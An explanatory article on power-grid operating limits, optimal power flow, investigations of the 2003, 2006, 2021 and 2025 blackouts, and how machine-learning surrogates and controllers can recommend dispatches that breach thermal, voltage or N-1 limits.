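# Keeping AI recommendations within the physical limits of the power grid

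## Grid limits and how recommendations reach the control room

An electricity grid carries power from generators to consumers over lines and transformers, each with a limit on how much it can carry. Transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage networks, keep flows and voltages within limits by adjusting generators, switching lines in and out and, as a last resort, disconnecting customers. Machine-learning systems can now propose many of these adjustments. A cheap and sensible-looking proposal can still overload a line elsewhere in the network, because the flow on each line depends on every generator and load. The safety of such a system depends on how often and by how much its proposals break a limit, and on what checks are made before a proposal is carried out.

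### Voltage, power and their limits

Engineers model a grid as a set of buses connected by branches. A bus is a node where lines, generators or loads connect, usually part of a substation. A branch is a line or a transformer. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work such as turning motors and heating rooms. Reactive power flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. It delivers no net energy, but it uses line capacity and strongly affects voltage, which drops where reactive power is short. It is also hard to send over long distances, so a shortage in one region is hard to cover from another.

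Grid voltages range from a few hundred volts in a street to several hundred thousand on a long-distance line. To put them on one scale, engineers divide each voltage by its nominal value and express the result in per unit (pu). On a line with a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts, 1.05 pu is 420 kilovolts and 0.95 pu is 380. Voltage limits at a bus are commonly set at 0.95 and 1.05 pu. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early attempt to train a voltage controller, uses these limits for its normal range.

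Lines and transformers have a thermal limit, or rating, because current heats them. A line can carry its normal rating indefinitely. Because the metal takes time to heat up, the line can also carry a higher emergency rating for some minutes to a few hours, depending on the equipment and the operator's rules. When the flow is between the two ratings, the operator has that long to reduce it before the line sags too far or is damaged.

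A grid that is within its limits now can exceed them when equipment fails without warning. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. Operators therefore aim for N-1 security, meaning that the grid would stay within limits after losing any single element. A line at 70% of its rating can be a problem if losing a neighbouring line would push it to 130%, which no meter on the line would show. The operating envelope is the set of grid states in which every limit holds, both now and after the outages that the operator considers.

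### Calculating the flows

A power-flow calculation takes the generation, the load and the layout of the network and returns every voltage and every line flow. In the full version, AC power flow, each bus has a voltage magnitude V and a voltage angle θ, which measures how far the alternating wave at that bus runs ahead of the wave at a reference bus. On a line without losses between buses i and j, the active power is

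$$P_{ij} = \frac{V_i V_j}{x_{ij}} \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Power flows from the bus whose angle leads to the bus whose angle lags. A companion equation gives the reactive power, which depends mostly on the difference in voltage magnitude. The products and sines make the equations nonlinear, so software solves them by repeated approximation. Sometimes it finds no answer, either because it started from a poor guess or because no physical state of the grid fits the inputs.

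DC power flow is a linear shortcut. The name is misleading, since no direct current is involved. It sets all voltage magnitudes to 1 pu, ignores losses and treats the angle differences as small enough for the sine of an angle to equal the angle itself, which leaves

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

A computer solves the DC power flow approximation very quickly, and the answer is often close for active power on high-voltage lines. However, the approximation does not calculate voltage magnitude or reactive power, so a set of generator outputs can pass every DC check and still push the voltage at a bus below 0.95 pu.

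### Optimal power flow

In a power-flow calculation someone has already chosen the generator settings. Optimal power flow (OPF) searches for the cheapest settings that respect the power-flow equations and all limits. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, give the standard AC form, which minimises the total cost of active generation. With P<sub>g</sub> for the output of generator g and c<sub>g</sub> for its cost per megawatt-hour, the objective is

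$$\min \sum_g c_g P_g$$

and the constraints, written here in voltage magnitudes and angles, are:

- Power balance at every bus n: $P_n^{gen} - P_n^{load} = P_n(V,\theta)$ and $Q_n^{gen} - Q_n^{load} = Q_n(V,\theta)$, where Q is reactive power and the right-hand sides are what the power-flow equations send from the bus into the network.
- Generator limits: $P_g^{min} \le P_g \le P_g^{max}$ and $Q_g^{min} \le Q_g \le Q_g^{max}$.
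- Voltage limits at every bus: $V_n^{min} \le V_n \le V_n^{max}$.
- Thermal limits on every branch from m to n: $I_{mn} \le I_{mn}^{max}$, where I is the size of the current.

Another constraint sets the angle at a reference bus to zero, since only differences between angles matter. The AC problem is non-convex, so a solver can stop at a dispatch (a set of generator outputs) that no small change would improve, even though a cheaper one exists. Replacing the AC equations with the DC ones turns the problem into a linear program, which computers solve reliably, but it leaves out voltage.

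Security-constrained OPF adds the N-1 requirement by repeating the network constraints for every outage on a list, so a longer list makes the problem larger and slower to solve. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes its security-constrained OPF as slow enough that staff have to limit the scope of the studies they run in real time. Much of the interest in learned substitutes comes from this slowness.

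### A network with three buses

A three-bus network shows how a single limit can change a dispatch. Lines of equal reactance x join buses A, B and C in a triangle, and the load at C is 150 MW. A generator at A produces at 20 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh) and one at B at 50 euros per MWh. Either could supply the whole load alone. Line A-C can carry at most 80 MW, while the limits on the other two lines are high enough not to affect the dispatch.

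Let P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> be the two outputs, and take C as the reference bus, with an angle of zero. Under the DC equations each generator's output equals the sum of the flows leaving its bus:

$$P_A = \frac{\theta_A - \theta_B}{x} + \frac{\theta_A}{x}, \qquad P_B = \frac{\theta_B - \theta_A}{x} + \frac{\theta_B}{x}$$

Doubling the first equation and adding the second removes θ<sub>B</sub> and leaves 2P<sub>A</sub> + P<sub>B</sub> = 3θ<sub>A</sub>/x. The flow on line A-C is θ<sub>A</sub>/x, a third of that sum. Because the generators together must supply 150 MW, P<sub>B</sub> equals 150 − P<sub>A</sub>, and so

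$$F_{AC} = \frac{2P_A + P_B}{3} = 50 + \frac{P_A}{3}$$

The formula describes how power splits between two paths. Power from A can reach C directly or through B. The path through B has twice the reactance, so two thirds of the power takes the direct line and one third goes through B. Power from B splits the same way, so a third of B's output reaches C through A, on line A-C. That line therefore carries 50 MW even when the generator at A is off.

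If price were the only consideration, A would supply all 150 MW for 3,000 euros an hour, but line A-C would carry 100 MW, 20 MW over its rating. The line carries 50 + P<sub>A</sub>/3 MW, so P<sub>A</sub> can be at most 90 MW if the flow is to stay within the 80 MW rating. The cheapest permitted dispatch therefore takes 90 MW from A, the cheaper generator, and 60 MW from B, and costs 90 × 20 + 60 × 50 = 4,800 euros an hour.

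| Output at A (MW) | Output at B (MW) | Flow A-C (MW) | Flow A-B (MW) | Flow B-C (MW) | Cost (euros per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 100, over the limit | 50 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 90 | 60 | 80 | 10 | 70 | 4,800 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 5,250 |

Each megawatt of generation moved from B to A saves 30 euros an hour and adds a third of a megawatt to the flow on line A-C. The cheapest permitted dispatch is therefore exactly at the line's limit. This is common in OPF because a limit raises the cost only when the optimum lies on it. A small prediction error in the wrong direction then violates the limit. The figures also cover only the intact network. A separate calculation is needed to check whether 90 and 60 MW would remain acceptable after the loss of a line.

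### From measurement to command

Data in a real control room is less tidy than the loads and flows in the table. Substation sensors report flows, voltages and switch positions every few seconds through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Readings can be late or wrong, and many points have no sensor. A program therefore looks for the set of bus voltages and angles that best fits both the measurements and the network records. The result is called the state estimate, and it is the control room's picture of the present grid. If the records show a switch as closed when it is open, the error can pass into every later calculation.

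Contingency analysis starts from the state estimate. The software simulates the loss of one element at a time, runs a power flow for each case, and lists the outages that would overload a line or push a voltage outside its allowed range. The operator weighs this list against written procedures, planned maintenance and experience, may simulate a remedy, and then decides what to do. In North America, this decision is made by staff certified by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards there. The operator then sends a SCADA signal to a switch or generator, or telephones a power plant, and the next round of measurements shows the effect.

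Some control already happens without a person. Protection relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. In many electricity markets, a program for security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), a relative of OPF, sends generators new output targets every few minutes. Conventional software like this is vulnerable to bad input data. ERCOT traced most of the price anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous data going into SCED, and reported that some such problems could escape its rule-based checks for more than six months. Even an exact solver solves the wrong problem if its load figure is wrong, and a learned system that reads the same data has the same weakness.

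Learned systems can enter this sequence at several points, but most of those in use today enter early, supplying information without proposing actions. ERCOT has machine-learning tools that forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible consumers from two hours to a week ahead. In August 2025 it listed faster security-constrained OPF and language-model support for operators only as potential uses. A year later, Wilden (2026) similarly reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities apply AI to maintenance priorities and demand forecasts, and that uneven outputs and outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use.

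Analysis is the second route by which AI can reach the control room. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* quotes Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who says that operators examine a handful of scenarios when there may be billions of plausible ones. His teams train models on voltages, power and frequency, and he claims the models speed up studies of new data-centre connections by up to a thousand times. This figure comes from a developer and applies to planning work, where an engineer has time to recheck a doubtful result.

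A learned system can also propose a remedy after contingency analysis has found a problem and before the operator decides. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers facing a congested line with little automated support, who look for remedies by hand, using their experience to choose which simulations to run. If a learned system proposes the remedy, its output is a proposed action, so the grid's physical limits apply to it directly and an error can mean recommending the wrong action.

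### Three kinds of learned system

An OPF surrogate is a neural network that predicts OPF solutions directly from load data. For the three-bus network, it would take in 150 MW of load at C and return generator outputs near 90 and 60 MW. Developers train it to match solutions that conventional software has computed for a large number of cases. Once trained, it makes a prediction in a small fraction of the solver's time. Giraud and colleagues compare two designs on test systems of 57 to 793 buses. The first predicts each generator's active power and voltage setting, then uses a power-flow solver to compute the rest of the grid's state, which guarantees that power balances exactly whenever the solver converges. The second predicts the voltage at every bus, so line currents can be calculated algebraically without a solver, but its errors leave a mismatch between the power that loads draw and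 the power that the predicted voltages would deliver.

A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error in a simulator, where training steers it towards actions that earn a higher numerical reward. In the transmission task of *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for such controllers, one controller runs a 118-bus grid with 54 generators and 186 lines through a simulated day in 48 half-hour steps. It receives, among other inputs, the last flow on each line as a fraction of capacity, and it outputs which generators should run and the preferred production of each. The controller in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) makes smaller changes, adjusting a generator's output by up to 50 MW in steps of 5 MW, or its voltage setting by up to 0.05 pu in steps of 0.01 pu. The software keeps those voltage settings between 0.95 and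 1.05 pu. Thermal limits, both with the network intact and after a single outage, are part of the reward, whose weights the researchers tuned by hand. Other controllers change the topology, which is how lines and substation sections are connected. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), learned controllers have done well at this in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions under nominal operating conditions.

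In a language-model agent, a large language model, which generates text by predicting the next word or word fragment, interprets a request and calls other software to fulfil it. An operator might ask in plain English for the cheapest dispatch that keeps line A-C within its rating; the agent would set up the case, run an OPF solver and report 90 and 60 MW. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) describe two examples in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*. GridMind connects a language model to OPF and contingency solvers, and Grid-Agent pairs a planning agent with a second agent that tests the plan in an isolated simulation. They recommend that the model plan and explain, that a trusted solver compute every number, and that a separate gate check the result before it reaches the operator. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that this separation of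 language from calculation is becoming a central design principle for power-system agents. The two are separated because text prediction does not enforce the power-flow equations, so a figure the model has made up can look exactly like one from the solver.

### Advice and automatic execution

Any of these systems can serve as an adviser or a controller, depending on how its output is used. The assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) is an adviser. It produces a set of switching actions in less than a second, which leaves the operator more time to judge them. It also assesses the actions, partly by running a contingency analysis on the grid states that would result. The operator evaluates the candidates and chooses one, and the assistant then reads the new state of the grid.

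GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch-German operator TenneT, has put this kind of advice into practice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, one of whom works at TenneT, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. They use "AI" broadly, since the method they name is quality-diversity optimisation, a search for many good solutions that differ from one another. The tool presents evidence for and against a range of possible actions, whereas a conventional recommender offers one answer to accept or reject. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool showed that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. That figure describes what the strategies could achieve and doesn't measure how often operators took the advice.

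With automatic execution, the output goes straight to the equipment without human review. Research controllers usually work this way, in simulation. The voltage controller in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* set the voltages of five generators on a 14-bus test system. Early in training, it needed two actions to clear one set of voltage violations, and the first left some buses outside the allowed band. On a live grid, customers would have received the wrong voltage until the second action. After about 5,000 practice runs, the controller cleared six violations in a single action. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, Thayer and Overbye (2020) noted that human operators still did most voltage control on transmission systems. From their own experiments on systems of up to 500 buses, they concluded that learned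 controllers did not yet consistently beat conventional methods.

An AI system's advice can turn into execution without anyone deciding to give it control. If a surrogate replaces the solver inside dispatch software, its predictions become generator targets every few minutes. Language-model agents blur the line between advice and execution in another way. *A-CPES* (2026) proposes a framework for such agents in energy systems, on the grounds that dispatching work grows with the size of the system while the number of licensed dispatchers cannot keep pace. The agent runs in an outer loop that starts each decision cycle and calls SCED and other models as tools. The paper identifies a problem with authorising this loop, which pursues a goal, under existing rules that authorise actions. On the three-bus network, an operator who approves "lower A to 90 MW and raise B to 60" has approved two numbers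 that anyone can check against the 80 MW limit. If the operator instead approves "relieve line A-C at the lowest cost", the software chooses the numbers and which limits to test.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test newer AI tools for operators in the laboratory's own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tools combine learned models with explicit knowledge of the physics, and are intended for uses such as planning power shutoffs during wildfires and keeping electricity flowing during a hurricane. The laboratory's researchers speak of augmenting human oversight, which would keep the tools advisory. POWER also lists a federal award to the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" that would bring agents to distribution systems,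 the lower-voltage networks that deliver power to homes and businesses.

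## What happens when a limit is breached

An operator usually has some minutes to act on an overloaded line, but a voltage outside its band can disconnect equipment within seconds. Either kind of breach can spread when protective equipment disconnects one element and the power it was carrying overloads the next.

### Heat in a conductor

Current heats a conductor through its electrical resistance, and sunlight heats it further. Wind and radiation carry heat away. The temperature stops rising when the gains equal the losses:

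$$I^2 R + q_{sun} = q_{wind} + q_{radiation}$$

Here I is the current, R is the conductor's resistance per metre, and each q is a flow of heat per metre. To set a rating, engineers choose a maximum conductor temperature, assume some weather and solve for I. Capping the temperature limits sag and keeps conductors and connectors from ageing too fast, as T&D World explains. The standard method, IEEE 738, leaves the weather assumptions to the user, according to IEEE, the engineers' association that publishes it.

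Because resistive heat grows with the square of the current, 10% more current produces 21% more heat, and 25% more current produces 56% more. The temperature follows with a delay. ELEK's *Factors affecting bare conductor current ratings*, a vendor's technical guide, describes two conductors at 55 °C whose current suddenly rises to a level that will heat them to about 90 °C. Over the first hour their temperature follows a roughly exponential curve:

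$$T(t) = T_{end} - (T_{end} - T_{start})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The time constant τ is longer for a conductor with a larger heat capacity, which warms more slowly.

On the three-bus network, taking all 150 MW from generator A puts 100 MW on line A-C, 25% over its rating. Suppose the line has been carrying its rated 80 MW at a steady 90 °C in 30 °C air, its emergency limit is 100 °C, and its thermal time constant τ is 15 minutes. Suppose also that cooling is proportional to the difference between conductor and air temperature, and that heating from the sun can be ignored. At its rating, the line is 60 degrees hotter than the air. The overload produces 56% more heat, so the line would settle 94 degrees above the air, at 124 °C, and would pass 100 °C after about five minutes. With a smaller error, such as an OPF surrogate recommending 102 MW from A instead of 90, the line carries 84 MW and settles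 at 96 °C, which the operator can tolerate for as long as the emergency rating lasts.

Heated metal expands, so an overloaded line hangs lower between its towers. If it comes close enough to a tree or another line, current arcs across the gap and causes a short circuit. Aluminium that stays too hot for long also loses strength permanently, and this damage adds up over repeated overloads with no immediate sign.

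A line's rating is only as reliable as the weather assumptions behind it. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, assumed a wind of 1.9 metres per second in many of its summer emergency ratings. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the wind at some places near Akron was between 0 and 0.6 metres per second, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). On a summer day, a conductor can go from 60 °C in a morning breeze to 100 °C in hot, nearly still air. A recommendation that stays within the rating on file can therefore still overheat a line on a calm day.

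### Voltage too high or too low

When a generator or line disconnects, nearby voltages change within a fraction of a second, whereas metal heats slowly.

High voltage strains insulation, and insulation failure can destroy equipment. Owners fit generators and transformers with relays that disconnect them above a set voltage, some immediately and others after a delay. This protects the disconnected equipment, but if it was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage further for everything still connected.

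Lines also affect voltage. The electric field around a line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, and the magnetic field absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. A lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, which raises the voltage, while a heavily loaded line lowers it. Relieving a line's thermal loading can therefore create a voltage problem.

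Low voltage can end in collapse. Take a source at a constant voltage E that feeds a load through a line of reactance x, and let the load draw active power only. If θ is the angle across the line, the power-flow equations give a load voltage V = E cos θ, and the delivered power is

$$P = \frac{EV}{x}\sin\theta = \frac{E^2}{2x}\sin 2\theta$$

The power delivered, P, is greatest at 45 degrees, where it equals E²/2x and V is 71% of E. If customers demand more than this, no voltage satisfies the equations. In practice the voltage falls until motors stall or relays disconnect equipment. With E at 1 pu and the load voltage at the usual lower limit of 0.95 pu, the line delivers 59% of its maximum, which leaves a comfortable margin. Real grids often have a smaller margin, because loads that draw reactive power lower the maximum and a generator that reaches its reactive limit can no longer hold E constant.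 Many motors and electronic devices also draw more current as the voltage drops, so the line absorbs more reactive power and the voltage drops further.

### Losing N-1 security without an overload

A grid that has lost N-1 security can have normal readings on every meter and still be in more danger than a grid with an overload of a few percent, which is visible on the meters and may do no harm. An example is the cheapest permitted dispatch on the three-bus network, 90 MW from A and 60 MW from B. The table shows its flows after one line fails, if generation and load stay the same.

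| Line lost | Flow A-C (MW) | Flow between A and B (MW) | Flow B-C (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 10, from A to B | 70 |
| A-B | 90, over the limit | – | 60 |
| A-C | – | 90, from A to B | 150 |
| B-C | 150, over the limit | 60, from B to A | – |

If line B-C is lost, A-C becomes the only path to the load. It then carries 188% of its rating and produces about 3.5 times as much resistive heat as it would at its rating. Under the same assumptions as before, it would pass 100 °C after about one minute. Changing generator outputs doesn't help, because all 150 MW must flow through that line. The operator would have to disconnect 70 MW of customer load. If a relay opens line A-C first, everyone at bus C loses power. This dispatch would pass a check that covers only the intact network.

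### How one trip leads to the next

If the power from a lost line overloads a second line, the second may sag into an obstacle or its relay may disconnect it. The power then shifts again, onto fewer lines. Later failures tend to come faster because the remaining lines are more heavily loaded and voltages are lower.

Protection relays can speed this up. The most common type on transmission lines, the impedance relay, divides the voltage it measures by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the result is small and the relay opens the line. According to the Task Force, engineers typically set these relays to respond immediately to a fault within the nearest 80% of the line, and after a short delay to a fault slightly past the far end. Another setting, called zone 3, covers faults well beyond the line as a backup and waits one or two seconds.

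A heavy overload at low voltage can give the same impedance reading as a distant short circuit. If the current is 120% of the rating and the voltage is 91% of nominal, the measured impedance is 76% of its value at full load and normal voltage. The Ohio line whose loss set off the 2003 cascade was in roughly that condition, with no short circuit, when its zone 3 relay opened it. The relay operated as designed.

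A cascade can also cut a region off from the rest of the grid. If the region generates less power than it uses, its frequency falls below the normal 50 hertz in Europe or 60 hertz in North America. Automatic schemes then disconnect blocks of customers to restore the balance between supply and demand.

### What four investigations can and cannot establish

Official investigations of four events between 2003 and 2025 provide evidence of what happens when limits are breached or actions go unchecked. None of them identified a learned system as a cause. The Task Force attributed the 2003 blackout to poor understanding of the system, weak awareness of its condition, untrimmed trees and inadequate diagnostic support. Investigators blamed the 2006 disturbance on poor coordination and on switching that nobody had tested by calculation, and they traced the 2021 split to a switch that opened on overcurrent.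 The root-cause diagram for the 2025 blackout in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, lists problems with voltage control, reactive power and generators disconnecting.

These investigations cannot show whether a learned system's recommendation has ever led to a breached limit on a live grid. If an operator followed bad advice and then corrected the resulting overload, there would be no blackout for a panel to investigate.

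### North America, August 2003

The 2003 blackout began with a loss of N-1 security that went unnoticed by FirstEnergy's operators, whose alarm software had failed at 14:14. The Task Force's modelling indicates that the grid in northern Ohio could withstand any single outage until 15:05, when the Harding-Chamberlin line touched an overgrown tree and disconnected at 44% of its rating. No other line was overloaded, but if the Hanna-Juniper line failed next, a third line would exceed its emergency limit. Under the reliability rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this. Hanna-Juniper hit a tree after 26 minutes, at 88% of its rating.

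The loading on another line, Star-South Canton, jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating. This was within its emergency rating, but nine minutes later the line touched a tree and disconnected. The Task Force blamed all three failures on the height of the trees, not excessive sag. Overloads played a much larger part in the failures that followed. Power moved to lower-voltage lines, which heated and sagged into objects below them. One carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating before it failed at 16:05:55. Two seconds later the zone 3 relay opened the Sammis-Star line, the last high-voltage path into northern Ohio from the southeast.

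After a first phase that lasted an hour, the cascade took seven minutes. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had disconnected. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of load in an area with about 50 million people.

Operators tried one remedy at 15:35, when a neighbouring utility asked for a 350 MW cut in power trades to relieve the Star-South Canton line. The Task Force later calculated that the cut would have had little effect, because the line was mainly carrying power for local customers. The request was unusually large and aimed at the right line, and only a calculation of the flows could have shown that it would not work. The investigators concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed would have prevented the blackout.

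The companies also used different limits for the Sammis-Star line. FirstEnergy rated it at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of active and reactive power combined), while its neighbours used 1,076 MVA as the emergency rating. A flow between those two values could pass FirstEnergy's check even though it exceeded the limit its neighbours used.

### Continental Europe, November 2006

In 2006 the loss of security followed from a planned action. The German operator E.ON Netz had arranged with its neighbours to switch off the 380-kilovolt Conneforde-Diele line in the early hours of 5 November. It then moved the switching to an earlier time and told them very late, according to *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* (2006), the interim report of UCTE, the association of continental grid operators. E.ON Netz judged the effect of the switching, and of a change of connections at its Landesbergen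 substation, from experience and ran no numerical simulation, the trade journal Modern Power Systems reported in its account of the root causes. Preliminary calculations afterwards confirmed that the company's grid and some of its links to neighbours did not meet the N-1 criterion. The wider system had met the security standards until the line was out of service, according to UCTE (2007).

The critical limit was the current at which relays would disconnect the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line. The relays at its two ends had different settings, and E.ON Netz did not specifically consider this difference even though the line was carrying a very high flow. From about 22:10 on 4 November, automatic protection disconnected many lines in northern Germany. The European grid split into three areas, according to the regulators' group ERGEG. Frequency dropped sharply in the western area, and more than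 15 million households lost power.

The staff's estimate of where the power would go was like an untested prediction from a neural network, because it came from experience with similar situations and nobody checked it against the power-flow equations before acting.

### The European split of January 2021

The 2021 event began at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, where a switch called a coupler joined two busbars, the metal bars to which lines connect. ENTSO-E established in *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021) that the coupler opened because the current through it exceeded its limit. This separated the lines to the north-west, on one busbar, from the lines to the south-east, on the other. Power that had passed through the substation moved to neighbouring lines and overloaded them.

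The Subotica-Novi Sad line in Serbia tripped on overcurrent at 14:04:48.9. Impedance relays then opened other lines, and less than 20 seconds later, at 14:05:08.6, the continental grid split in two, according to the timeline in Modern Power Systems. Frequency fell briefly to 49.745 hertz, Bos (2021) reported for the Swiss operator Swissgrid in *The systems and processes worked correctly*.

This time the damage was small. The event disconnected 233 MW of customer supply, and operators reconnected the two parts after about an hour, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *How BiH, Croatia, Serbia TSOs reconnected two grid regions* (2021). ACER, the European regulators' agency, credited swift coordination between operators in *Continental Europe electricity system separation incident 8 January 2021* (2021). Learned controllers that rearrange substation connections can change the flow through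 a coupler as well as on lines, so a check on their proposals needs to cover both.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe to result from a cascade of overvoltage disconnections. A 49-member expert panel published its final report on 20 March 2026 and found no single root cause, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports from Spain and reconnecting lines. These measures also left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage, which was still within the operating range at that point.

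Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed. From 12:32:00 voltages rose again as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their active output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less as their output fell. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. A further 727 MW near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW in several provinces over the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power further and pushed the voltage higher. At 12:33:19 the generators in Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation. More than 50 million people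 lost electricity, according to Power Magazine.

Spain's voltage limits left almost no room for error. The rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts (1.09 pu) in transient conditions, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The panel found that some generators had relays set below the required level. Digital Substation reports that the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network rose above 435 kilovolts during the cascade. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

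Automatic load shedding operated as planned but did not help. Its main purpose was to correct shortages of generation, which lower the frequency. Disconnecting customers does this, but it also reduces the load on lines, which raises the voltage.

The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that the combined circumstances far exceeded the N-1 criterion, and the operators' calculations had shown the system to be N-1 secure that morning. The investigation panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel's account deserves more weight because Red Eléctrica was explaining a failure of its own grid, but the two accounts are compatible. An N-1 study that removes one element and assumes that every other generator stays connected will not reveal a chain of overvoltage trips, so a learned system whose proposals pass the study could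 still move the grid towards such a cascade.

The voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds. This did not qualify as a voltage violation because European rules for classifying incidents count only voltage deviations longer than 30 seconds, according to the section of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). If a test of a learned controller averages voltage over half a minute, it could also miss such a breach. Human approval would not have been a safeguard at that stage, because only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the first loss of synchronism.

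## How numerical models come to recommend violations

OPF surrogates and reinforcement-learning controllers can recommend a violation even when the software runs as designed and the input data are correct. The causes are mostly in training, when developers choose what counts as an error and which grid conditions to include. Language-model assistants have additional problems.

### Solutions that lie on a limit

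The cheapest permitted dispatch on the three-bus network, 90 MW from A and 60 MW from B, loads line A-C to exactly its 80 MW rating. Developers commonly train a surrogate to minimise the mean squared error between its predictions and the solver's answers. For a single generator and N training cases, this error is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{P}_i - P_i\right)^2$$

where P<sub>i</sub> is the solver's output for case i and the P with a hat is the prediction. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so predictions of 87 and 93 MW for generator A score equally badly, although only one of them overloads the line.

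| Output at A (MW) | Output at B (MW) | Squared error at A | Flow A-C (MW) | Cost (euros per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 63 | 9 | 79 | 4,890 |
| 90 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 4,800 |
| 93 | 57 | 9 | 81, over the limit | 4,710 |

The dispatch with 93 MW also appears to save 90 euros an hour compared with the optimum. Someone who compares surrogates by squared error and cost would prefer the one that recommended it. No dispatch can cost less than a true optimum without breaking a constraint, so a cost below the solver's is a warning sign. It isn't conclusive for AC problems, because the solver sometimes stops before it reaches the cheapest answer.

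If errors are equally likely in either direction, about half of the predictions for this load overload the line. Reducing the surrogate's typical error from 3 MW to 0.3 MW, for example, would make the overloads smaller but no less frequent.

Large grids can have many limits that bind at once. If ten limits bind, and the prediction errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of each limit, only one prediction in 1,024 would respect all ten. Real errors are correlated, so this figure exaggerates the problem, but the same effect is why a surrogate can predict every quantity accurately and still seldom produce a dispatch that meets every limit. Giraud and colleagues also warn that small approximation errors can break voltage, current or generator limits.

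Some of these errors are easy to correct. If a surrogate sets a generator above its maximum output, software can reduce the setting to the maximum. Line flows and most bus voltages can't be corrected this way, because nobody sets them directly. The flow on A-C depends on both generators, and lowering one generator's output means raising the other's. Developers can instead train the surrogate with a slightly lower line rating, but on this network each megawatt of margin on the line costs 90 euros an hour.

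### Good averages and bad cases

Training reduces an average over thousands of load cases, and a rare, severe violation hardly changes it. Giraud and colleagues tested a surrogate on 5,000 load cases it had not trained on. The surrogate predicts generator settings for a 300-bus grid. Its largest line-flow violation was 1.20 pu, 600 times the average of 0.002 pu.

Adding the grid's limits to the training problem doesn't remove this weakness if the limits only have to hold on average. Suppose line A-C can carry at most 80 MW, and developers require only its average flow to stay within that limit. A surrogate that puts 75 MW on the line in half the cases and 85 MW in the other half meets the requirement, even though 85 MW overloads the line.

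Owerko, Scaglione and Ribeiro (2025), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow with Pointwise Constraints*, compare this kind of average constraint with a pointwise constraint, which has to hold in every case. Let g(r) be the amount by which some quantity exceeds its limit under the loads r, so that g is negative when there is room to spare. The two requirements are

$$\text{average: } \; \mathbb{E}_r\left[g(r)\right] \le 0 \qquad\qquad \text{pointwise: } \; g(r) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } r$$

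In both versions, training gives each constraint a penalty weight, called a multiplier, and raises it for as long as the violation continues. With average constraints, all load cases share one set of multipliers, and room to spare in one case can offset a violation in another. With pointwise constraints, each case has its own multipliers, so the penalty for a case that stays in violation grows steadily, whatever happens in the others. Pointwise constraints require more storage, however. Owerko and colleagues estimate that the multipliers would take up about 6 gigabytes for a grid the size of Europe's high-voltage network and 10,000 load cases, an amount they consider significant but manageable.

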